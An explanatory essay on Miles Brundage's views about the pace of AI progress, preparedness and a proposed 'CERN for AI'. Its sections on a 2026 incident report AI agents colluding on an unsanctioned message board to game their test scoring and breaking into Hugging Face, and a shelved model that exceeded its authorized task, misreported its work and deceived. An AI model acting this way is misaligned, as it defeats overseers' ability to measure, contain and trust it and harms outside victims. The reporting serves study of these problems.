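# Miles Brundage on whether AI progress should be slowed, paused or accelerated

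## The question of pace and how Brundage frames it

Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher who spent more than six years at OpenAI. He now works outside the industry on the governance of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Some people want to halt progress on these systems, and others want it to go as fast as possible. Brundage has asked for a discussion that considers more than these two positions.

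In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024), Brundage outlines his career. He took a PhD in the human and social dimensions of science and technology at Arizona State University, held a postdoctoral position at Oxford and worked at the US Department of Energy. He joined OpenAI as a research scientist on the policy team, became Head of Policy Research, and was finally Senior Advisor for AGI (artificial general intelligence) Readiness, advising the executives and the board. He uses "AGI readiness" to mean the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. His teams started OpenAI's external red teaming, in which outsiders probe a model for dangerous behavior, and led the work on its first system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks.

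He announced his departure on Wednesday, October 23, 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported, and his last day was that Friday. The constraints on what he could publish had become too much for him, though he thought it reasonable for a company to have some. He also wanted to be, and to appear, less biased than an employee can. He is now the founding executive director of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), according to Lawfare's contributor page, *Miles Brundage*. The move matters to the question of pace because Brundage thinks AI is improving very quickly and that policymakers should act with more urgency, and he observed that people often dismiss this claim as hype when it comes from industry.

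### Pause, slowdown, pacing, acceleration

A pause halts the training of more capable AI systems for a fixed or open-ended period. A slowdown reduces the rate at which capabilities improve without stopping improvement altogether. Acceleration raises that rate. Its strongest supporters call their view "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, and hold that technological progress, including AI, should go as fast as possible.

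"Pacing" is a newer term, and people use it differently. It came into wider use with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI development. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) defines pacing as intervening to delay when AI reaches a given capability level. By that definition, a pause is a drastic form of pacing. The blog Noahpinion describes the employees' statement more narrowly, as a request for the option to slow progress toward fully automated AI research.

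A pause and a slowdown can delay AI progress by the same amount but have different effects. Suppose that companies, left alone, would reach some level of capability in twelve months. A six-month pause would delay that to month eighteen, and so would a slowdown to two thirds of the normal rate. During the slowdown, developers and regulators would see a series of intermediate systems and could learn from each. During the pause, they would see nothing new for six months, and work would then resume at full speed, or faster if chips had piled up. Someone could favor a slowdown and reject a pause for this reason. Someone else could prefer a pause because it would be easier for inspectors to check whether a very large training run was under way than to measure how fast work was progressing.

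A person can reject a pause and still favor pacing. The AI safety researcher Daniel Eth, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to declining to add a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, adds that most people who signed the 2026 statement want AI to progress at least as fast as the statement's opponents do, but fear a speed that those opponents don't expect.

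### The 2023 letter

The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of March 22, 2023 that has collected more than 31,000 signatures. The institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if companies could not arrange the pause quickly.

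Laboratories and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, so that any system that followed the protocols would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, AI developers would work with policymakers on new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) denied that it wanted a pause on AI development in general, and its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that the call did not cover systems already on the market. The FAQs also referred to models "larger" than GPT-4, where the letter had "more powerful". The change creates an ambiguity, because a developer knows how large a model will be before training starts but can only estimate how powerful it will be.

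In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, Mowshowitz supported the letter on balance but expected the pause itself to do very little, because companies could keep gathering data and refining existing models, then train a better successor six months later. He thought the pause would be valuable for showing that rival companies could coordinate at all. He also surveyed other people's reactions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked why the pause should last six months instead of six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the danger of human extinction from AI, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. The economist Tyler Cowen opposed the whole idea, partly because he distrusted the government's ability to regulate well. Much of the disagreement was therefore about length, end conditions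 and enforcement, which a yes or no to "a pause" does not settle.

Brundage's position on the letter is unclear. Neither his departure post nor *Time's Up for AI Policy* (2024) mentions it or judges any particular pause proposal, and he does not appear in Mowshowitz's survey. He worked at OpenAI in March 2023, but that does not establish his view. An employee need not share his employer's position, and OpenAI's was not simple, since FLI itself quoted an OpenAI statement that leading developers might at some point need to limit the growth of the computing power they use for new models. *Time's Up for AI Policy* asks for comprehensive US regulation, more technical expertise in government, better safety practices at companies and progress in international talks on military AI. It does not ask for a pause, but this is equally weak evidence because the list ends with "and much more".

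### The ideal pace

In his October 2024 departure post, Brundage asks what a serious dialogue about the "ideal pace of AI progress" would look like, "beyond 'e/acc vs. Pause AI'". He lists this as an open problem in "AI grand strategy", one of his six research interests, by which he means the big picture of how humanity makes sure that AI benefits everyone. He says the dialogue has to consider the real risks and benefits of continued development, as well as the policy options that actually exist.

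Brundage's reference to an ideal pace implies that AI could progress too slowly as well as too fast. This fits the rest of the post, where he writes that AI already has large benefits and large drawbacks, and that both could grow a great deal. He calls the growing polarization between people who attend to only one side very sad. He expects dozens of companies to have systems capable of posing catastrophic risks within a few years at most. He also thinks AI could, within years rather than decades, produce enough growth for people to retire early at a high standard of living, if governments ensure that the gains are distributed fairly.

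Brundage offers no formula for weighing these against each other, but the structure of the problem is simple enough to write down. Suppose a year's delay would cost society benefits worth B, and would lower the probability of a disaster of size L by an amount Δp. The delay is worth having if

Δp × L > B.

An accelerationist can reject the delay by arguing that B is enormous or that Δp is close to zero. A supporter of a pause can answer that L is so large, up to the loss of everyone alive, that even a tiny Δp justifies the delay. Both arguments depend on the size of these quantities, so a third person could accept parts of each.

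The clause about policy options matters because Δp depends on who delays and what they do with the time. If one company stops and its competitors carry on, the probability of disaster may hardly change, or could even rise if the company that stopped was the most careful one. A delay is more likely to reduce it if all the leading developers take part and use the time to fix known weaknesses. So there may be no single ideal pace. Brundage seems to allow for this when he asks, in the same list, which actions make sense if a treaty on AI is possible and which make sense if it is not. In 2024 he found existing proposals for handling international competition over AI either bad, such as racing a rival country as quickly as possible, or too vague to assess.

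Supporters of a pause can reasonably reply that weighing risks against benefits is the wrong procedure. FLI's letter sets a different rule, that developers should not build powerful systems until people can be confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. That puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. Under such a rule, large expected benefits do not justify taking a risk that nobody understands, and uncertainty is a reason to wait. Mowshowitz, though friendly to the letter, thought this standard was close to a de facto ban, since hardly any technology with wide social effects could meet it in advance. Brundage's question leans toward weighing, but it does not rule out a threshold for the worst outcomes. A person could consistently weigh most harms against benefits while refusing to accept more than some fixed chance of catastrophe.

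The phrase "e/acc vs. Pause AI" also oversimplifies what people had proposed by 2024. FLI had asked for a limited halt to one kind of training, and several of the objections Mowshowitz collected were about the proposal's terms and likely side effects and did not come from enthusiasm for maximum speed. This oversimplification is perhaps another reason to want a better discussion.

### A "social cost of silicon"

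Brundage's most concrete suggestion for such a discussion is two sentences long. He notes that energy and climate policy have quantitative frameworks, though contested ones, that reduce overall impacts to a single number. He asks whether AI could have something similar and suggests calling it "the social cost of silicon".

The model is the social cost of carbon: an estimate, in money, of the harm that one additional tonne of carbon dioxide does to society over all the years in which it affects the climate. Economists typically run a combined model of the climate and the economy twice, once along an expected path of emissions and once with a little extra carbon dioxide. They compare the damage year by year, discount later damage to its present value, and add it up:

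social cost = sum over all years t of D(t) / (1 + r)^t

Here D(t) is the extra damage in year t per extra tonne, and r is the discount rate, which sets how much less a future dollar counts than a present one. A government can use the result to weigh a cut in emissions against its cost. If the figure were $100 a tonne, a rule that prevented a million tonnes of emissions would bring $100 million in benefits, and would be worth adopting if it cost less than that.

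Even for carbon, the answer depends heavily on assumptions such as the discount rate. At 2 percent, $1,000 of damage in 100 years counts as about $138 today, compared with less than $8 at 5 percent. The choice of rate might matter less for AI, because many of the harms that worry Brundage could arrive within a few years, and over five years the same two rates give about $906 and $784. But it would still matter greatly for any permanent harm.

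Other difficulties would be worse for silicon than for carbon. The first is choosing the unit to which the cost would apply, which Brundage does not specify. Computing power is the natural candidate, and elsewhere in the post he quotes a paper he worked on that calls it "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". But a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, while an hour on an AI chip may be used to design a medicine, test a model for safety or train a system that helps attackers break into computer networks. Better algorithms also keep changing how much capability developers can get from an hour of computing. Developers can now improve performance by using more computing power when a model answers a question as well as when they train it, so a charge on training alone would miss part of the effect.

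The social cost of carbon measures only damage, and analysts count the value of the electricity or transport separately. With AI, some of the benefits also spill over to people who never paid for them, and Brundage thinks markets alone do not spread those benefits far enough. If an estimate counted both harmful and beneficial spillovers, the social cost of some uses of AI could in principle be negative, which would argue for a subsidy. Elsewhere in the post, he asks how a tax on computing power would compare with a "robot tax". He does not connect this question to the social cost of AI, but a tax meant to make developers pay for the harm they cause needs an estimate of that harm.

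Rare disasters are probably the largest obstacle. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. If a year of development at a given speed has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing it, the expected cost is $10 billion. At 1 in 100, it is $1 trillion. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to help choose between those probabilities, and informed people's estimates differ by more than a factor of a hundred. A single published number would hide this disagreement unless it came with a very wide range. The exercise might still improve on trading slogans by making people state which probability they believe.

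Last, a price per unit of computing power accounts for the quantity used but not the speed of progress, which is what Brundage is asking about. A trillion chip-hours could do much more harm if used over two years rather than ten, because laws, security measures and safety research take time to catch up. The cost of a chip-hour would therefore have to vary with the date, as the cost of a tonne of carbon does, and with how well prepared companies and governments are when developers use it.

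## Why Brundage thinks preparation lags behind capability

Brundage thinks that companies and governments are badly prepared for the AI that is coming. In two posts from late 2024, he says that AI capabilities are improving very fast, that nobody is ready for them, and that readiness will not catch up by default, though he has not set these claims out as a formal argument. His immediate conclusion is that policymakers need to act urgently. The three claims do not settle whether AI should also slow down.

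### The forecast

Brundage wrote *Time's Up for AI Policy* in December 2024, on the day OpenAI announced o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. He thought it "almost certain" that within a few years companies would build and deploy AI that outperforms humans in nearly every cognitive domain. The o3 results convinced him that superhuman coding and mathematics would come much sooner than many people expected. He wrote that society had barely begun to prepare for that, let alone for superhuman legal and medical reasoning, or for automated employees that could quickly learn almost any job done on a computer.

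The forecast rests on how developers train these models. A language model first learns to predict text from the internet, and developers then adjust it according to how well it does on real tasks. Brundage argues that with enough trial and error, AI can outperform people at any well-defined task. He expected developers to do far more of this trial-and-error training, combine it with agents that operate a computer, build much bigger data centers, and hand more AI research over to AI, none of which needed a new paradigm. He thought developers would run short of ideas, chips or energy only if there were a war over AI or a catastrophe that led to a government crackdown, and wrote that "we're much more likely to run out of time to prepare."

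Brundage admits that he has no airtight argument, and at one point he simply asks readers to trust him that the predictions of AI companies' chief executives are not hype. This is weak support from someone who had left one of those companies two months earlier. His better argument is that the companies had no secret insight and the evidence was already public, so outsiders could judge it for themselves.

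### The bet with Gary Marcus

Ten days after the o3 post, Brundage publicly bet on the forecast against Gary Marcus, a scientist and author known for his skepticism about generative AI. Marcus and Brundage set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which lists ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

An ordinary adult might manage four of the tasks: following the plot of a new film, doing the same for a new novel, writing accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two need an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs without invented cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a user who is not a programmer. The other four are at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries,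 and translating published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The two men left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. A panel of judges with wide discretion will decide.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Someone who cared only about the stakes would need to be at least 91 percent sure of winning to accept those odds (20,000 / 22,000). But early in 2025, 54 forecasters answering Metaculus's question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17 percent chance of winning.

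The bet is still open, but results from 2026 favor Brundage on several of the tasks. OpenAI's newer model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It also scored 99 percent on ARC-AGI-3, where an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, an ability similar to what the video game task requires. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, followed in November 2026. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* that the proof and a report on AI speeding up AI research alarmed many people in the industry. The judges might still hesitate to count the proof as a Nobel-caliber discovery, because the bet asks for "little or no human involvement" and the mathematician Levent Alpöge guided the early work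 of Anthropic's model Claude.

Brundage's expectation about automated research is also coming true. Anthropic warned in a securities filing that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #193*).

So the charge of hype looks weaker now for mathematics. The phrase "nearly every cognitive domain" is harder to assess. Mathematics and games suit trial-and-error training because a computer can check whether an answer is right. Nobody has a comparable test for a great novel or screenplay, and if AI fails at both, Brundage needs it to succeed at all eight remaining tasks to win his bet. He could lose on the writing tasks and still be right about the speed that matters for policy, since an AI system can break into a computer network without being able to write an Oscar-caliber screenplay.

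### What readiness means

Brundage uses "AGI readiness" to mean the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. By this definition, a company that builds a well-behaved model but lets someone steal it is not ready, and neither is a country where AI is safe and secure but benefits only a few people. He also distinguishes OpenAI's readiness to handle increasingly powerful capabilities from the world's readiness to manage them, which includes the ability to regulate OpenAI.

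The definition mentions "increasingly capable" systems and sets no endpoint. Brundage considers "AGI" an overloaded term that encourages binary thinking about a time before AGI and a time after it. Obsolete's *End of an Era* quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. A model could become dangerous at hacking well before it met that standard, and a government that waited for AGI to be declared would act too late. Brundage's team at OpenAI was working on a scale of levels instead. In a June 2025 post listed on *Miles's Substack*, he compared AI to a liquid because people can have more or less of it and it tends to spread.

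OpenAI has since used "AGI" in just the way Brundage distrusts. It welcomed the public to "the AGI era" when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The article's more useful news was that Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means it can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A regulator could act on that rating, but it is hard to see what anyone should do differently because OpenAI has announced an AGI era.

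### Not ready, or not on track?

In October 2024, Brundage judged that neither OpenAI, nor any other frontier lab, nor the world was ready. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He added that whether they are on track to be ready at the relevant time is a different question. A town with half a flood wall in June is not ready for a flood, but it is on track if it will finish the wall in September and the rains come in November.

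He left that second question open, writing that the answer depends on how safety and security culture develops inside companies, how regulation changes their incentives, how capabilities unfold, and how difficult safety turns out to be. But he thought the remaining gaps were large enough to occupy him for the rest of his career. When he remarked two months later about running out of time, he was saying that time is likelier to run out than ideas, chips or energy. That sounds gloomier, but it is not quite a prediction that time will run out.

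Even a firm judgment of "not on track" would not by itself justify slowing down. Suppose a dangerous capability is one year away and adequate preparation is two years away. Delaying the capability by a year would close the gap, but so would preparing in half the time. Justifying a slowdown also requires showing that preparation can't be sped up enough, perhaps because new institutions take years to build or because researchers can't test safeguards on systems that don't exist yet.

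Brundage's first answer was to speed up preparation. He wanted Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which oversees exports of advanced chips. He made security the top priority, since a government can't govern AI without controlling where model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, end up. He still saw a place for fundamental thinking about AI policy, but only about the later stages, when AI would already be superhuman. The immediate steps, such as solid security, needed action. "We don't have time for 10,000 more papers," he wrote. In his summary of another 2024 post, carried on Reletter's *Miles's Substack* page, he calls success at AI governance doable and "not especially mysterious", though a lot of work.

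Besides supporting faster preparation, Brundage was not sure such rapid progress was ideal and thought there should be "brakes", according to a note to the Marcus bet.

### Why he came round to forecasting

Brundage once thought the speed of AI progress mattered less for policy than many of his colleagues believed. A few years before he left OpenAI, he told members of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, that forecasting might not be the best use of their time. He reasoned that many good policies are worth adopting whether powerful AI is three years away or fifteen.

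By October 2024 Brundage had changed his mind. He now thought that most policymakers will not act unless they see a situation as urgent, so someone has to explain credibly why it is urgent, if it is. He pointed to the many warnings about pandemics before COVID. He thought the best evidence would combine measurements of what AI can do, extrapolations of those measurements, and analysis of what particular policies would achieve.

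Brundage changed his mind about politics more than about policy. He could still believe that a well-funded safety institute is a good idea on any timeline, but his view of how it gets funded changed. He also saw that the plan might fail, because governments could still move slowly even if forecasting became very rigorous. And if the forecasts turn out to be wrong, officials who hurried to prepare will be slower to do so the next time.

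### Why companies cut corners

Brundage thinks preparation won't catch up with capability by itself, partly because private and social interests diverge. A company that releases a model early gets the revenue, while other people suffer much of any harm the model causes. He grants that commercial incentives encourage safety in some ways, but thinks it would be irresponsible to rely on them, particularly for risks that are ambiguous, new, spread over many people, or unlikely but catastrophic.

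The rest of his answer is that companies don't trust each other. They can't easily prove that they are being careful without exposing valuable or dangerous information, so each assumes that the others will cut corners to get ahead, now or later.

A small example shows how these two problems differ. Suppose two companies each choose whether to be careful or to cut corners. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 4. If both cut corners, each gets 2. If only one cuts corners, it gets 3 and the careful one gets 0. A company that thinks its rival will be careful with probability p does better by being careful if

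4p > 3p + 2(1 − p), that is, if p > 2/3.

Each company would prefer that both be careful, but at p = 1/2 both cut corners. Reliable inspections could fix this by raising p, without changing either company's preferences. But if the reward for being the only one to cut corners rises from 3 to 5, because outsiders bear the harm from accidents, each company does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does. Inspections alone then achieve nothing, and the companies need a rule with penalties. Brundage's two explanations therefore call for different remedies, and he wants both regulation and better verification.

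When Brundage left OpenAI, he said that his remarks on corner-cutting were not specifically about the company. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on the safety of superhuman AI until May 2024, criticized it directly. Obsolete quotes him as saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that about 700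 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026) explains in a summary of the investigation that the attackers' most common reason was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scoring.

The incident is strong evidence that OpenAI was not ready. OpenAI says its agents had been using such message boards during training since May. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a major warning shot in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence. The incident is weaker evidence that OpenAI cut corners. A company can fail to contain its agents because it spent too little on security or because it did not foresee what they would do. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether its safeguards were adequate.

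That restriction supports Brundage's point about verification. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and unusual access to staff, but they still could not check OpenAI's report on the incident or its plans to prevent another. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Brundage wanted to persuade policymakers with measurements of AI capabilities, but these agents were trying to corrupt a measurement, a difficulty he did not discuss in 2024.

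In 2024, Brundage saw no large gap between what the labs had and what the public could use. That claim is now outdated, because the main model in the break-in was an internal one.

### The model OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after internal tests raised safety concerns (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorized task and on telling users what work it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). The company also saw high levels of deception (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

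OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a crowded market, though no law mentioned in these reports required it to. This is evidence against the view that competition always defeats caution, but it fits Brundage's more modest claim. He would expect commercial incentives to help here, because an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a faulty product, and customers would notice.

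OpenAI's behavior in August is harder for him to explain. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had critical hacking abilities, so it expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. The victims of such hacking would mostly be outsiders, so OpenAI's private interest in caution was weaker. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described it as possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model because of cyber concerns. Still, the pause came a month after the break-in, when OpenAI had its reputation to protect, and Astra was released within four weeks.

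The two decisions also show how much the public depends on a company's word. OpenAI designed the tests, set the standard and announced the results. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* presented that model as better than an earlier one at staying within its authorized scope. Weeks later, the planned successor failed to meet the company's standard on the same point. The newer model may have been worse, or the standard may have risen. Outsiders can't tell which, including competitors deciding how careful to be.

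Anthropic fits the same pattern. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower progress in capabilities, yet ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports one group's estimate that the company is developing its systems twice as fast as last year. A company that would gladly slow down if its rivals did, but doesn't expect them to, would behave in the same way, so the speedup doesn't show that the calls are insincere.

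## When Brundage would slow down, and what would make it possible

A company gains little by slowing down alone, because its rivals carry on. In December 2024, Brundage sketched a plan in which the leading developers would gradually merge their most advanced work into one project, far enough ahead of everyone else that it could wait when safety required it. He calls this a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory where many countries jointly built and manage expensive instruments.

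In *My recent lecture at Berkeley and a vision for a "CERN for AI"* (2024), Brundage describes a civilian project that pools the resources of many companies and countries, though its data centers could be in different places. He compares the AI industry to a world where one person has to put up each building alone, without all the necessary skills, while award-winning architects warn that a mistake could kill everyone. He was not sure this was the right plan, but he thought it lacked support mainly because nobody had worked out the details. The European think tank CFG has since tried to do so in *Building CERN for AI*, which lists Brundage among the people who gave input or feedback.

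### The four steps

The project would begin with security. Brundage observes that no data center today is both big and secure. Governments would press chipmakers to build in protection against theft and tampering, since no single AI company has much bargaining power with Nvidia. The members would then build large, secure data centers, and an agency such as the US National Security Agency might regularly try to break in. This step would succeed once nobody could remove a model's weights without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people. Brundage wants to keep the weights secret but most of the project open, because a secretive project would miss useful criticism and could look like an attempt to race ahead.

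In the second step, the members would work together on safety. Companies would try to break each other's models, use AI to automate safety research, and let outside scientists study the most capable systems without giving them copies. They would also agree on which milestones to set as they scale up, what to test at each one, and how much risk to accept.

The members would combine computing power, engineers and trade secrets only in the third step, to build AI well beyond human level. Brundage expects this AI to outperform any human organization at any well-specified task on a computer. In the fourth step, the project would share the benefits with the world, partly through weaker versions of its models.

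Brundage shortens this to "the 5-4-5 Plan", which means reaching level 5 security for model weights, then level 4 safety, then level 5 capabilities. Each number is the top of a different scale, so the 4 doesn't mean he wants less safety than security. The security scale comes from RAND, a research organization. He puts capabilities last because thieves, including reckless ones, would probably steal any advance the project couldn't protect. Theft would also wipe out the project's lead, which gives it time for safety work.

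AI would keep improving during the first two steps of the plan, and Brundage expects progress to speed up in the third, because the project could move chips from safety research to capability research and would combine computing power and knowledge that are now divided among companies. He thinks this acceleration is probably desirable if safety and security are going well, and that even a relatively reckless third step might be safer than the present course. That last claim is hard to accept without more argument, because a reckless project with everyone's chips could reach dangerous capabilities sooner than a reckless company could.

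### The condition for slowing

Brundage writes that the project's capability work "could slow down for a bit" if it has not solved safety in time to meet the agreed risk tolerance. That tolerance is the highest chance of catastrophe that the project's members accept in exchange for the next step in capability. The slowdown could come during or after the second step, or midway through the third, and staff and chips could meanwhile go to beneficial uses of existing systems. He presents the slowdown as a possibility and does not specify how large it should be.

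As an example of a tolerance, he asks whether people should accept a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of catastrophe to reach the next tier of capability. He wants experts, governments and the public to debate this openly, since everyone bears the risk. They would have to define a tier as well as a number. If each of n steps carries a risk r, the total risk is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

Over ten steps, a one-in-a-million chance per step comes to about 1 in 100,000, while a 1 percent chance per step comes to 9.6 percent. A project could also double its allowance by splitting one step into two.

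Measuring such small risks is harder still. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore take about three million realistic tests without a failure, and the system would have to behave the same way when nobody was testing it. Developers would have to rely on arguments about why a system is safe, and experts may disagree about those. Brundage recognizes part of the problem when he asks what would count as a sufficiently rigorous estimate. Without an answer, a very strict risk tolerance might turn his brief slowdown into a long halt.

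### How much time a lead buys

Brundage's case for merging the leading projects rests on what he calls "breathing room", the time a developer can spend on safety before a less careful competitor catches up. Several companies now have similar capabilities, so none has much breathing room. If one project were far ahead, a small rival could not overtake it even by ignoring safety completely. But Brundage concedes that the project could slow down only so much and for so long, depending on how many developers remain outside and how good they are, and the people running it might not know either of those things. He therefore doesn't think the CERN for AI is sufficient on its own.

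A little arithmetic makes the limit clearer. Suppose a rival needs L months to reach the project's present level, and the project slows to a fraction s of the rival's speed. The rival draws level after

t = L / (1 − s) months.

With a three-month lead, the project could stop for three months, work at half speed for six, or work at three-quarters speed for a year. In each case it would give up three months of progress.

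Today's leads are short compared with the delays people now propose. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention could keep up. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined legislation instead. The legislation would include a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A regulator could lengthen that period.

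The lead of closed models over open-weight ones, which anyone can download, gives a sense of how long this wait is, though neither Brundage nor Amodei makes the comparison. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on December 3 the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. If the wait delayed closed developers only once, and by exactly its own length, a 60-day wait would reduce their lead over Kimi to 33 days, and a 90-day wait would reduce it to three.

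The actual delay could be shorter, because research would continue with the previous model, or longer, because small delays would compound. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effect in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Their 126-day delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI) is longer than Kimi's lag, but it would build up over the whole period before ASI, so subtracting it from today's lead would be misleading.

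The comparison is also incomplete. Raschka's figures come from benchmark scores of released models, while companies have stronger ones internally. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of tasks models can complete. Developers of open-weight models may learn from closed ones, and if they do, they would slow down too. And Anthropic's closest competitors include American companies that would have to obey the same law, so waiting need not make it fall behind them.

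People who favor slowing down disagree about whether the American lead over China is long enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that it is long enough to allow reasonable precautions. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the lead, and so probably requires an international agreement. Brundage's plan is closer to Lifland's view. He wants the United States to lead the project at first, but says it can't put off the question of China for long.

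### Objections to a single project

Merging the best AI into one project could give enormous power to whoever runs it, and Brundage accepts that a badly designed version would make things much worse. He says the project's members can centralize AI development without centralizing control. Electric utilities, for example, tend toward monopoly, so governments require them to provide wide access. Governments and the public could help set the project's risk tolerance and the rules for how its AI behaves, and the most serious decisions could require many parties' approval. He would leave some decisions to people chosen by lottery, because a country with a secret AI project might otherwise vote to slow the shared one while its own caught up.

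This is only a partial answer, because a utility that defied its regulator would face courts and police, while people in control of superhuman AI might have little to fear from either. Most of Brundage's safeguards against such a takeover are in the first step, where he calls for clear limits on who can change a model's behavior, strong protection for whistleblowers, and a way to remove leaders.

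Brundage acknowledges that the project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy. He would keep its duties narrow, leave work such as chipmaking to companies that do it better, and decide in advance how to wind the project down if it failed. An inefficient project would slow down whether or not safety required it, and outsiders would use that time to catch up.

Some of those outsiders might be running what Brundage calls rogue projects. He expected member countries to watch for them with the surveillance and espionage they already use. In 2024 he thought China might compete more directly on computing power within several years. But he thought the members' project would still get more from its chips, because it could draw on talent from around the world. It could also divide its technical secrets among different teams, so that no single leaker would know them all. He admits that dividing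 them too much could make the project harder for outsiders to trust.

He is less sure what a lead achieves if some capabilities are dangerous no matter who is ahead. If AI can design a new biological weapon, an attacker may not need the best model in the world. A lead then only delays others from reaching the dangerous level. Brundage would have the project use its own AI to strengthen society's defenses in the meantime, and he thinks physical protection against biological threats could also help. The value of the delay would then depend on how quickly people could build those defenses.

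Brundage says his plan is a lot like the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and might fail too. The Soviet Union would not accept that plan. He points out, though, that companies created modern AI, whereas governments and their militaries created nuclear weapons, so the interests at stake are different. AI also depends on a supply chain with very few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes a $100 million machine that is essential for producing advanced chips, while North Korea built nuclear weapons on a comparatively small budget. The small number of suppliers is the more useful difference for enforcement, but it may not last, since China is trying to build its own supply chain.

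Brundage suggests starting with small reciprocal steps. One company might commit 1 percent of its computing power, a second would match it, the first would go to 3 percent, and so on, so that nobody took a large risk at any one time. Members could also sign commitments that take effect only once enough others have signed. Both methods make joining safer, but a company that expects to win the race would still need a reason to give up its position. Brundage offers several, including government contracts, prestige and the wish to avoid nationalization.

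### Inspectors and auditors

A looser arrangement would leave companies and countries separate but let inspectors check what they do. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for pursuing this instead, through an "IAEA for AI" modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Brundage likes both ideas. He considered the limits of an IAEA for AI in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, written in June 2025 while bombs were falling on Iran.

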